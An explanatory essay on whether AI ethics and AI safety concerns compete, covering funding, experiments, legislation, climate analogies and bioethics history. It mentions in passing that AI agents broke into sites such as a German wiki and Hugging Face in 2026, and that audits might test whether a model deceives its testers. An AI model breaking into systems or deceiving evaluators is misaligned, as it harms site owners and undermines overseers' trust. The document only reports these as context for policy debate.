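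The incidents did not change some critics' minds. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan discussed them in October with Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, and still thought the predictions of doom were mistaken. A week later the technology journalist Paris Marx told Goodman (2026), in *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, that "a mix of science fiction and delusion" was distracting people from real harms.

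The incidents are only indirect evidence of motive. OpenAI admitted one of the break-ins, at a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it. When Futrelle wrote, the company had not confirmed others that security researchers alleged at more than two dozen sites. A company that wanted to advertise how dangerous its products are would have had little reason to keep quiet. But a company might gain from talking about a future superintelligence while playing down a particular break-in that somebody could sue over, which would fit Gebru's account of firms avoiding liability.

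Futrelle's evidence does not address the causal claim. Lennard could accept every detail of the break-ins and still argue that the alarm over them takes attention from people who live beside data centres. To answer her, Futrelle would need to show that the press and legislators help those people as much as they would have without the alarm.

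## The case for common cause and the case for staying separate

Whether or not their concerns compete, researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have to decide whether to work together. Some want to, because the same companies and opaque systems cause both kinds of harm. Others see a conflict over values and power, and expect the richer community to absorb the poorer one. In models from the philosophy of science, separate groups sometimes discover more, which suggests another reason to stay apart.

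### Shared causes and shared remedies

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) made an early proposal for bringing the two sides together. He called people who want attention to go to existing AI "presentists" and people who want it to go to AI that could transform the world "futurists". Baum pointed out that both can appeal to equality. Many futurists believe that every life counts the same, whenever it is lived, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now. This can lead them to pass over racial bias in today's courts, which others oppose because they also believe in equality.

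Baum suggested dividing people instead into "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Societalists focused on present AI and those focused on future AI could then together promote a norm that AI researchers care about the effects of their work, technical research that helps with both weak and powerful systems, and policies general enough to outlast changes in the technology. He thought it was often best to start with present problems, since they interest more people. He hoped that researchers who got used to asking about the effects of today's AI would keep asking as systems grew more powerful.

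AI safety has since grown far faster than AI ethics at the main conferences, so it did not need to wait for AI ethics to create the conditions for its growth. Baum's new division also leaves out a dispute that matters more now. Many safety researchers work for companies that build the most advanced AI and say they do so for the good of society. They would count as societalists, yet critics such as Timnit Gebru think nobody should try to build such systems.

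In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that dividing the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake because it hid the connections between the two camps' problems. A year later Prunkl and Whittlestone pointed to questions that neither camp was likely to study, such as how today's data-intensive applications might change people's expectations of privacy for decades. This question involves ordinary AI, so it does not interest people worried about superintelligence, and its effects are too distant for people dealing with present harms. Prunkl and Whittlestone chose to work on such questions because few others did.

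Bristow and colleagues list causes of harm that concern both communities, including competition between companies, developers' limited accountability and the difficulty of controlling AI. If the two communities' problems share a cause, one remedy may address both. A company that has to open its systems to outside inspection will find it harder to sell a biased product or a dangerous one. But a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Many ethics researchers want to reduce a few companies' control over AI, and publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, does that. It also lets criminals remove the model's safeguards, which worries safety researchers.

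Bristow and colleagues also warn that letting opinion sort into two camps leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who are persuasive because their usual allies would not expect them to say what they say. One example is an ethics researcher who calls for tests of whether AI can help make weapons. But surprising validators depend on some distance between the communities, since nobody is surprised when members of a single camp agree.

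### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way to cooperate without settling the main dispute. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had observed that people often agree on a particular decision while disagreeing about the theory behind it. For example, two people may support the same law protecting an endangered species, one because they value the species for its own sake and the other because it might yield a medicine.

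Applied to a law that makes AI developers admit independent auditors, the idea works as follows:

1. The two communities stop trying to settle which harm matters most.
2. They look for a specific rule that both might want, in this case compulsory audits.
3. Each checks the rule against its own reasons. Ethics researchers want auditors to find out whether a system treats some groups worse than others. Safety researchers want to know whether it deceives its testers.
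4. Both support the law in public, and neither has to endorse the other's reasons.
5. They go on arguing about everything else.

The disagreement returns when somebody has to fill in the details. If the auditors have time for only ten tests, an official must decide how many should look for discrimination and how many for deception. The agreement doesn't settle this, so the community with more influence over the official is likely to get the tests it wants. A rule that leaves less to officials, such as a duty to give any qualified researcher access, would be less likely to revive the disagreement.

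Some evidence suggests that such agreements are possible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to record how authors treated particular risks and remedies in the 163 papers not classed as disengaged. Of 1,254 judgements, about 71% were endorsements, 26% were acceptances with conditions and 1.4% were rejections, even though the collection included the confrontational papers. Nobody checked the model's coding independently, and authors may accept a remedy while distrusting the people who propose it. Still, the result suggests that few of these authors object to specific measures.

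Public oversight, including audits, is an example of such an opportunity going unused. It came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the fields, but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that did. Yet seven of the 26 ethics papers that confronted AI safety discussed it. The numbers are small, but in this collection ethics researchers mostly wrote about oversight when attacking AI safety.

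Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose connecting the two fields' research problems, but not their communities or worldviews. The first problem they suggest is what a test of an AI system proves. Ethics researchers have complained that many standard tests never define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might only be detecting words such as "not". Both groups are asking whether a measurement means what its users think, and they could work on that without agreeing about extinction. Another shared problem is the ways in which many AI systems might fail together. Only six of the 163 papers, all written before the Hugging Face break-in, dealt with this.

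Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh doubt that the two communities can merge, given their different priorities and funders, and think a forced synthesis could weaken both. They also deliberately set aside aims that may be incompatible, but opponents of unity think those aims are the central issue.

### Why some expect unity to mean absorption

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known version of this objection in 2024. They attribute companies' efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, to seven overlapping ideologies. They call these TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman machines or life spread through space. Many AI safety researchers came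 from the rationalist and effective altruist movements, and longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres called these ideologies "a central reason" why OpenAI and Google DeepMind pursue AGI.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out Gebru and Torres's argument. All seven ideologies in the bundle have close links to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and Gebru and Torres find that the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ is still common among followers today. Billionaires sympathetic to the ideas have given them tens of billions of dollars. Believers expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction, and companies can present themselves as protecting humanity from extinction while they build unsafe products. Gebru's institute, DAIR,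 describes this on its own page, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, as using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. If Gebru and Torres are right, an ethics researcher who joins a safety campaign lends credibility to the movement that is causing the harm.

Their paper also contains an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. In an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they say that engineers can evaluate a system by standard methods if it has a specific use, but nobody can properly test a system whose uses are undefined. A tester can check whether a program recognises tumours in scans, but there is no complete list of checks for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This is close to the safety researcher David Krueger's complaint that nobody knows how to build such systems safely.

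Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the label picks out assumptions common in Silicon Valley, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Gebru and Torres apply the label to both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to wipe out humanity, while Andreessen thinks sick people whom AI could have helped will die if it is delayed. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who also criticizes AI safety's technical agenda, has called the TESCREAL account highly polemical and said that it ignores other strands in the history of AI.

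Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't expect this worry more about climate change. Brennan is right if the danger is as large as Evan Hubinger estimates, since the expected loss among people now alive would be reason enough to act. If the probability is one in a million, the expected loss falls to 8,000 lives, and people would probably also have to count future generations to put AI first. Values therefore matter more as the estimated probability falls. Brennan's reply also mostly doesn't address the point about money, because a movement can be sincere and varied and still have enough wealthy supporters to crowd out its critics.

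According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky therefore want much the same rule for opposite reasons, as an incompletely theorised agreement requires. Yet Torres describes the ideology attributed to Yudkowsky as "profoundly dangerous". Someone who believes that may think a joint campaign could do harm even if its demand were good.

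In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro are also suspicious of how AI safety is defined. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought took the white, middle-class man as its model of a human being and defined Black and Indigenous people as less than human. Silva and Oduro argue that the definition of AI safety similarly determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They cite Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

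Their most concrete evidence comes from leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which specify the dangers that would lead the companies to add safeguards. Most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no threshold for racial discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. Nvidia sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review, and Cohere includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms it considers.

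Safety researchers could answer that they rank dangers by size, and that extinction would kill Black people along with everyone else. Ranking by size explains why loss of control is on the companies' list, but it does not fully explain why cyberattacks are, since most don't threaten humanity's survival. Companies may instead have chosen dangers that a more capable model could suddenly make possible, whereas discrimination depends more on how customers use a product. The frameworks alone cannot show which explanation is right.

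Silva and Oduro's survey of conference papers also gives some support to the fear that a problem absorbed into AI safety can formally belong to the field and still get little attention there. One branch of safety research, the evaluation of harm and trustworthiness, includes biased outputs in its definition, but none of its 91 papers in the survey had race as a major topic. The survey's sorting rules partly explain this, so the result is only suggestive.

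### When separate groups discover more

Separation might be useful even if the communities had equal money and trusted each other. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed why scientists who all follow the most promising approach can do worse as a group than if they split up. Suppose four teams are working on a problem with two possible approaches, only one of which can work. Approach A has a 60% chance of being the right one and approach B has a 40% chance. Each team using the right approach has an independent 50% chance of success.

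| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.9375 = 56% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 72.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 75% |

If every team backs the likelier approach, all four will choose A, which gives the worst result in the table. Kitcher made the surprising point that a desire for credit can help. With all four teams on A, each has about a 14% chance of winning the credit, while a team that switches to B has a 20% chance, so one team moves. A second team would lower its own chances by following, so the teams settle with three on A and one on B, which is close to the best division.

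The benefit disappears if an approach needs many people before it can work. If B had no chance of success with fewer than three teams, an even division would succeed only 45% of the time, which is worse than putting everyone on A. Kitcher's model also assumes that everyone wants the same answer. AI ethics and AI safety mostly study different problems, so a fix for biased hiring software would not be the result safety researchers are looking for. Kitcher's model fits the two fields better where they share a problem, such as how to tell whether an AI system's explanation of its own decision is true.

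Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how much scientists should tell each other. In computer models published in 2007 and 2010, scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. Zollman found that communities with fewer contacts took longer to reach agreement but were more likely to agree on the better treatment. One of his examples was the cause of stomach ulcers. After a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers abandoned the correct idea that bacteria were responsible. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

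Suppose, to simplify, that an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows this yet. Two teams each try the new treatment on five patients and will drop it if fewer than half recover. Each team, working alone, has about a 32% chance of dropping the better treatment through bad luck. If the teams work separately, the chance that both drop it is about 10% (0.32 × 0.32). If they pool their ten patients and decide together, the chance is about 17%. Once both teams have dropped it, nobody collects the results that would reveal the mistake.

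The separate teams do have to compare results eventually, because in about 43% of cases exactly one of them gives up, and it will stay wrong unless it hears from the other. Separation matters little when evidence is plentiful. With 100 patients, a team would be misled less than 2% of the time, so early pooling would do almost no harm. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor confirmed in 2017 that Zollman's effect appears only when the better option is hard to identify.

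Evidence about future AI catastrophes is scarce, which favours letting more than one group form its own judgement. But AI ethics and AI safety researchers rarely discuss each other's arguments in print, so a community that went wrong might not find out. Scientists in Zollman's model can also learn from repeated trials, which would be impossible after an extinction.

### Four disputed questions

These positions depend on different answers to four questions, and the history of other divided fields has some bearing on each.

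The two sides disagree about whether concern is limited. Baum compared growing interest in AI's effects to a rising tide that lifts all boats, so that each community would gain from the other's campaigns. People who fear absorption expect one community's gains to come at the other's expense.

In Kitcher's and Zollman's models, approaches succeed because they work. Silva and Oduro think that in AI, money and political influence decide whose definition of the problem prevails. The order of events can help show which explanation fits. If funders and governments dropped a definition before there was any evidence against it, its defeat probably had little to do with its merits.

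Gebru and Torres are suspicious of research funded by people who share its ideology, but those funders may have found researchers who already agreed with them. A funder who hires a hundred such researchers can still change what a whole community studies without changing anyone's mind. Judging whether funding has supported a field or captured it requires knowing what its members studied before the money came.

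Stix and Maas think that communities can cooperate on a shared rule even if they disagree about the reasons for it. Critics of AI safety reply that allies also give each other standing, so it matters how a partner will use that standing later. It would be good evidence for Stix and Maas if two communities won a law together while still rejecting each other's reasons, and both kept their own programmes afterwards.

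## Does concern about one problem reduce concern about another?

Researchers need to test the causal part of the distraction claim separately for attention, money and law, because voters can worry about two dangers at once even though a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both.

### Public attention

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They registered their hypotheses before collecting any data.

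Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

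Reading about extinction made people take it more seriously. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
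|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). It did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000 and asked each to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The third result and its P value imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

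These ratings are not evidence of how legislators or funders behave. Participants could raise every score at once, but a committee chair with time for only one hearing has to choose its subject. Participants also answered right after reading five headlines, not after months of news. Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in a University of Zurich press release only that debate about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

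The experiments also fixed what people read, so they could not show whether editors drop stories about wrongful arrests to make room for stories about extinction. Studies of the news give some indirect evidence. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares the risks in news articles with those in research papers and finds that journalists put more weight on tangible harms to society, including misinformation and deliberate misuse. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp rise in news coverage of AI as a whole, so coverage of both subjects could have grown. But neither paper tests whether one kind of story displaced the other.

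*Attention on existential risk from AI*, a 2023 forum post, used Google search data to test whether interest in extinction displaced interest in other AI problems. Its author works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side. After extinction became news that spring, searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviation and searches for "algorithmic bias" by 0.5. The author then tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of growing interest in AI generally. Most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in extinction was associated with slightly fewer searches for "copyright" (−0.3) and "AI ethics" (−0.1), but more for Emily Bender (+0.4) and the Algorithmic Justice League (+0.3), which Joy Buolamwini founded. The author calls this weak evidence, since other events could have affected both kinds of search.

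Warnings about extinction may also compete less for attention than their critics assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they were studying what persuades people and did not test whether one concern distracts from another. All of this evidence predates the agent break-ins of summer 2026, which gave people who fear losing control of AI concrete examples to cite.

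### Money

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

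The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by the charitable grants platform Manifund, also covers twelve other funders. The amounts it lists add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | Community | Amount | Weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Safety | $351m in 2025; over $1bn expected in 2026 | Commitments, some of them spread over several years |
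| OpenAI Foundation | Mostly safety | About $250m expected in 2026 | An outside estimate; no list of grants published by November |
| Longview Philanthropy | Safety | About $60m in 2025; $200m expected in 2026 | The 2026 target has since disappeared from its website |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly safety | $35m in 2025; $64m in 2026 | Recommendations, which it has already revised once |
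| Humanity AI (ten foundations) | Mostly ethics | $500m over five years | Also covers education, the arts and national security |
| European AI & Society Fund | Ethics | €2.4m in 2025 | One fund among several in Europe |

The safety total is approximate. It counts some money twice, because one funder on the list gives to another, and much of the 2026 figure is planned spending. By the autumn, Coefficient's public database showed only about $287 million of AI and related grants for 2026, partly because the largest grants were missing. The total also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and most of what governments spend. Some company support reaches outside researchers. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of a £27 million fund for alignment research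 run by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

AI ethics relies on older, more general foundations for funding. Ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 (Omidyar Network, 2025). The members will make grants through their own programmes and through a pooled fund (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first pooled grants, which gave $500,000 each to Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR, the AI Now Institute and eight other organisations. Coefficient's largest safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is 320 times the size of DAIR's.

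Governments and companies have also funded ethics research. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon agreed to put up to $10 million each into research on fairness in AI, and in 2023 the British government announced £31 million for a university consortium on responsible AI. Total ethics funding is hard to calculate because much of the work is done by university departments and civil rights groups whose budgets also cover other subjects. But even if all of Humanity AI's money counted as ethics funding, it would average $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit to safety in 2026.

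None of Humanity AI's ten founders is among the funders in Manifund's bulletin, so the two communities mostly draw on different donors. The wide funding gap therefore does not show that safety took money from ethics. The early grants don't suggest a retreat from ethics either. According to the forum post on distraction, Ford gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the letters about extinction, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year.

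Displacement should be easiest to see inside Coefficient Giving, where AI safety competes with other causes for the same money. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion. On those round numbers, safety's share grew from about a quarter to about a third, but spending on everything else still rose by around $150 million. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced a further large promise from Coefficient for global health. However, AI ethics was never one of Coefficient's main causes, so these figures cannot show whether it would have become one if nobody had worried about extinction.

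European ethics funders report funding difficulties. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) mentions a record 325 proposals for one set of grants, in a year when the fund gave out €2.4 million in all. The fund's *Strategy 2026-2030* refers to "volatility and retrenchments in philanthropy" generally, but also reports growing recognition among donors that AI deserves their money. Neither document attributes the difficulties to AI safety.

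### Law

Concern about extinction does not seem to have crowded other harms out of the main American and European measures passed since 2023. If it had, we would expect those measures to deal with catastrophe and neglect discrimination, surveillance and fraud.

| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI (2023, revoked 2025) | Bias, fraud, privacy, lost jobs | Developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests |
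| EU AI Act (2024) | Bans some uses, such as social scoring; strict rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing | Developers of the most powerful general models assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Reasonable care against discrimination in decisions on jobs, housing and loans | None |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Almost none | Large developers publish plans for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
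| California SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots must follow a protocol when users mention suicide | None |

The EU AI Act is the best test, because its drafting began before the public alarm and finished after it. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 dealt mainly with particular uses of AI. ChatGPT and the extinction letters appeared while the European Parliament and national governments were still negotiating. The negotiators added duties for general-purpose models, but they also lengthened the list of banned uses. The new bans include scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and, in most cases, using AI to read employees' emotions.

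Protections against present harms have weakened since then. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on hiring, credit and policing, in some cases until December 2027, but kept the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Colorado's legislators had already delayed their own act that summer. In both places the pressure came mostly from businesses and officials worried about compliance costs and unfinished technical standards, and it would have worked against the rules even if nobody feared extinction.

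California's record is harder to interpret. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks, in September 2025. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work, objecting that it would burden employers who use even harmless tools. But he also signed the chatbot law that October, so the first two decisions may not reflect a preference for preventing catastrophes over addressing present harms.

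A statute's wording does not show how it will be enforced. If one agency has to use the same inspectors for biased hiring software and for dangerous models, the two problems could begin to compete only after both laws have passed.

### The taboo on adapting to climate change

Climate policy offers a longer test of this question. Specialists distinguish mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, from adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of warming with measures such as sea walls and hardier crops. Many environmentalists feared that talk of adaptation would weaken support for mitigation, because attention to nearer harms would distract from the long-term catastrophe. Some people make roughly the reverse claim about AI, that concern about a long-term catastrophe distracts from nearer harms.

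*Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins, Rayner and Sarewitz, 2007), published in *Nature*, recalled that adaptation had been a respectable option in the 1980s. It then fell out of favour. In *Misdefining "climate change"* (2005), the political scientist Roger Pielke argued that the 1992 UN climate convention had created a bias against adaptation by defining climate change too narrowly. The convention counts only changes in climate that people cause by altering the atmosphere, so protecting a town from the floods it had always had did not qualify as a response to climate change.

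Pielke and his co-authors thought that the taboo had done damage. One of their examples was Manila Bay in the Philippines, where officials had begun to worry about the sea rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year while groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres a year. The taboo may also have held back research. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, described the literature on what adaptation could achieve as less developed than that on mitigation.

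The taboo weakened soon afterwards. Al Gore, who had opposed adaptation in an earlier book, told The Economist, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention", and said he had changed his mind. Pielke noted the change with satisfaction in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set goals for both adaptation and mitigation. By the OECD's count, the money that rich countries provided or raised for adaptation in poorer ones grew from about $10 billion in 2016 to $32 billion in 2022, while money for mitigation grew from about $42 billion to $70 billion.

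These figures rule out a simple swap of one for the other, but mitigation might have grown even faster without adaptation. *Facts and Myths*, a guide from SRM360, an organisation that informs the public about geoengineering, points out that nobody can observe the world in which adaptation stayed taboo. Some philosophers think the old fear was justified. Peeters (2025), in *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, argues that public attention to adaptation, carbon removal and geoengineering encourages people to rely on them and so delays emission cuts. Peeters bases this argument on incentives and does not measure the delay.

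### Experiments on geoengineering

Researchers have tested whether one concern displaces another in the case of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Displacement should be likely here, because geoengineering offers another, apparently cheap remedy for the same warming. Economists call this danger moral hazard. People with fire insurance, for example, may take less care to prevent fires. AI ethics and AI safety are less likely to displace each other, because people don't see fixing a biased risk score as a way to protect humanity from losing control of AI.

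*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) tested whether reading about solar geoengineering makes people less willing to act on climate change, and found no significant effect. In the study, 2,284 Americans each read three short texts, with unrelated topics included to hide the study's purpose. One group read a passage on solar geoengineering, a second read one on ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third read nothing on climate. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts and could give the money to a charity. In the geoengineering group, 15.4% gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.3% and 14.8% in the other two groups. The groups also did not differ significantly in clicks on a climate petition, support for a carbon tax or intentions to cut personal emissions.

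Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested for the size of the effect, and ruled out a change of five percentage points or more in the share of people donating to the climate charity. The charity could still have lost nearly a third of its donors, since that share was only about 15%. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results. In one, reading about geoengineering reduced support for mitigation, while in two others it increased support for a carbon tax or willingness to pay for emission cuts.

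*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from a much larger study. The researchers showed messages to about 340,000 Facebook users and measured their interest in supporting a large American environmental organisation. Geoengineering messages worked about as well as ordinary climate messages, except when they used extreme messengers or framings. But Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?*, 2024) that public opinion matters much less than "what vested interests want". An oil company might use geoengineering as an argument against a carbon tax even if no voter had changed their mind. AI companies could use the risk of extinction in the same way, and neither these experiments nor those of Hoes and Gilardi would detect it.

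Policymakers may also overestimate how easily the public is distracted. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a game about climate disaster in which players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, although players acting as policymakers partly expected it. A government that avoids a subject for fear of distracting the public may be trying to prevent a reaction that would not occur.

### What grows and what people have to share

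Public concern, charitable giving and the range of harms covered by law have all grown in recent years, so a gain for one AI community has not required an equal loss for the other. Places on a meeting's agenda are more limited. At the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk were about catastrophic dangers, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Adding a second session on fairness would have required dropping one on catastrophe or lengthening the meeting.

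Skilled people are also scarce, at least over a few years. Coefficient says the main limit on its work is now staff time, and it encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries. If those groups recruit people who would otherwise have audited hiring software, AI ethics could lose researchers without losing funding. The steady ethics share of papers at the main AI conferences suggests that this had not happened on a large scale by 2025, but Coefficient's spending has grown much faster since then.

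A single budget also has to be divided, however fast it grows. In October 2026 Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). At the company's valuation of nearly $1 trillion earlier in the year, those shares would be worth almost $50 billion, about 100 times the size of Humanity AI. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political giving but has said little about which causes it will support. If both communities apply, they will compete for the same money on a scale neither has seen before.

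## Bioethics: human survival or dilemmas in the clinic

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in biology and medicine. When the field was forming around 1970, some of its founders wanted to study threats to human survival, and others wanted to study what doctors and researchers do to individual people. The second group got the money, jobs and official standing, whereas in AI most of the charitable money now goes to the community that worries about survival.

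### One word with two meanings

Van Rensselaer Potter, a cancer biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Bioethics, the Science of Survival* (1970) that nobody could work out how people should live without understanding ecology. He called for ethics of land use, wildlife, population and consumption, among others, and wrote that the "survival of the total ecosystem" was the test of any system of values. He wanted bioethics to combine biological knowledge with human values, and people trained in it to propose public policies for human survival. His inspiration was Aldo Leopold, a conservationist at the same university, who had described people as members of a community that includes soil, plants and animals.

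Potter thought he had invented the word "bioethics". According to *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*, the German pastor Fritz Jahr had used it in the 1920s to describe a more compassionate attitude towards animals and plants, but Potter did not know of his work.

In 1971 the physician André Hellegers opened the Joseph and Rose Kennedy Institute for the Study of Human Reproduction and Bioethics at Georgetown University, with money from the Kennedy family's foundation. Scholars there used "bioethics" to refer to dilemmas faced by patients, doctors and research subjects, such as when a doctor may switch off a respirator or what a researcher must tell a volunteer.

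Later writers rely heavily on two articles about this contest by Warren Reich. *The Word "Bioethics": Its Birth and the Legacies of Those Who Shaped It* (1994) described a "bilocated birth", with the word appearing in Wisconsin and Washington at almost the same time. *The Word "Bioethics": The Struggle Over Its Earliest Meanings* (1995) examined what each side meant by it. The contrast was less sharp at first than it later became. According to *The History of Bioethics* (Stevens, 2014), Reich found that the Georgetown approach was also "global" in some senses, and that the Hastings Center, a research institute founded in New York in 1969, had originally wanted to cover environmental health. Reich had worked at the Kennedy Institute of Ethics and edited its encyclopedia, so he was describing a contest that his own colleagues had won. He nevertheless credited Potter with using the word first.

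### Why Georgetown's meaning prevailed

Hellegers had money from the beginning. In a letter for the Joseph P. Kennedy, Jr. Foundation (1972), Sargent Shriver wondered whether it was "premature to speak of there being a field of bioethics", but the foundation was already paying for most of what a field needs. Six months after it announced a grant of $1.35 million, the institute had five ethicists at work, four of them on the foundation's money, and Shriver wanted to hire four more at $25,000 a year each. The ethicists had started on an *Encyclopedia of Bioethics*, and there was money for a journal if the scholars wanted one. Shriver also expected to raise $75,000 a year for an information centre that would serve legislators and journalists as well as scholars.

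Potter worked in a cancer laboratory. *Van Rensselaer Potter*, a memoir by Whitehouse, a neurologist who worked with Potter in his last years, mentions plans for a Center for Bioethical Sustainability at Wisconsin. Potter was still trying to set it up shortly before he died in 2001. Whitehouse also thinks the Kennedy Institute gained influence from being close to power in Washington. Hellegers soon testified there, and a U.S. Senate hearing record from 1973–74 lists him as a witness.

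Money and location counted for more because hospitals wanted what the new scholars produced. In 1969 the parents of a baby with Down syndrome at Johns Hopkins Hospital refused permission for surgery that could have repaired the baby's blocked intestine. Staff left the baby in a corner of the nursery, where it starved to death over 15 days. After a film about the case caused outrage, the hospital announced a review board with members from several disciplines to advise on difficult cases. Such a board needs people who can help it decide about one patient by the end of a meeting.

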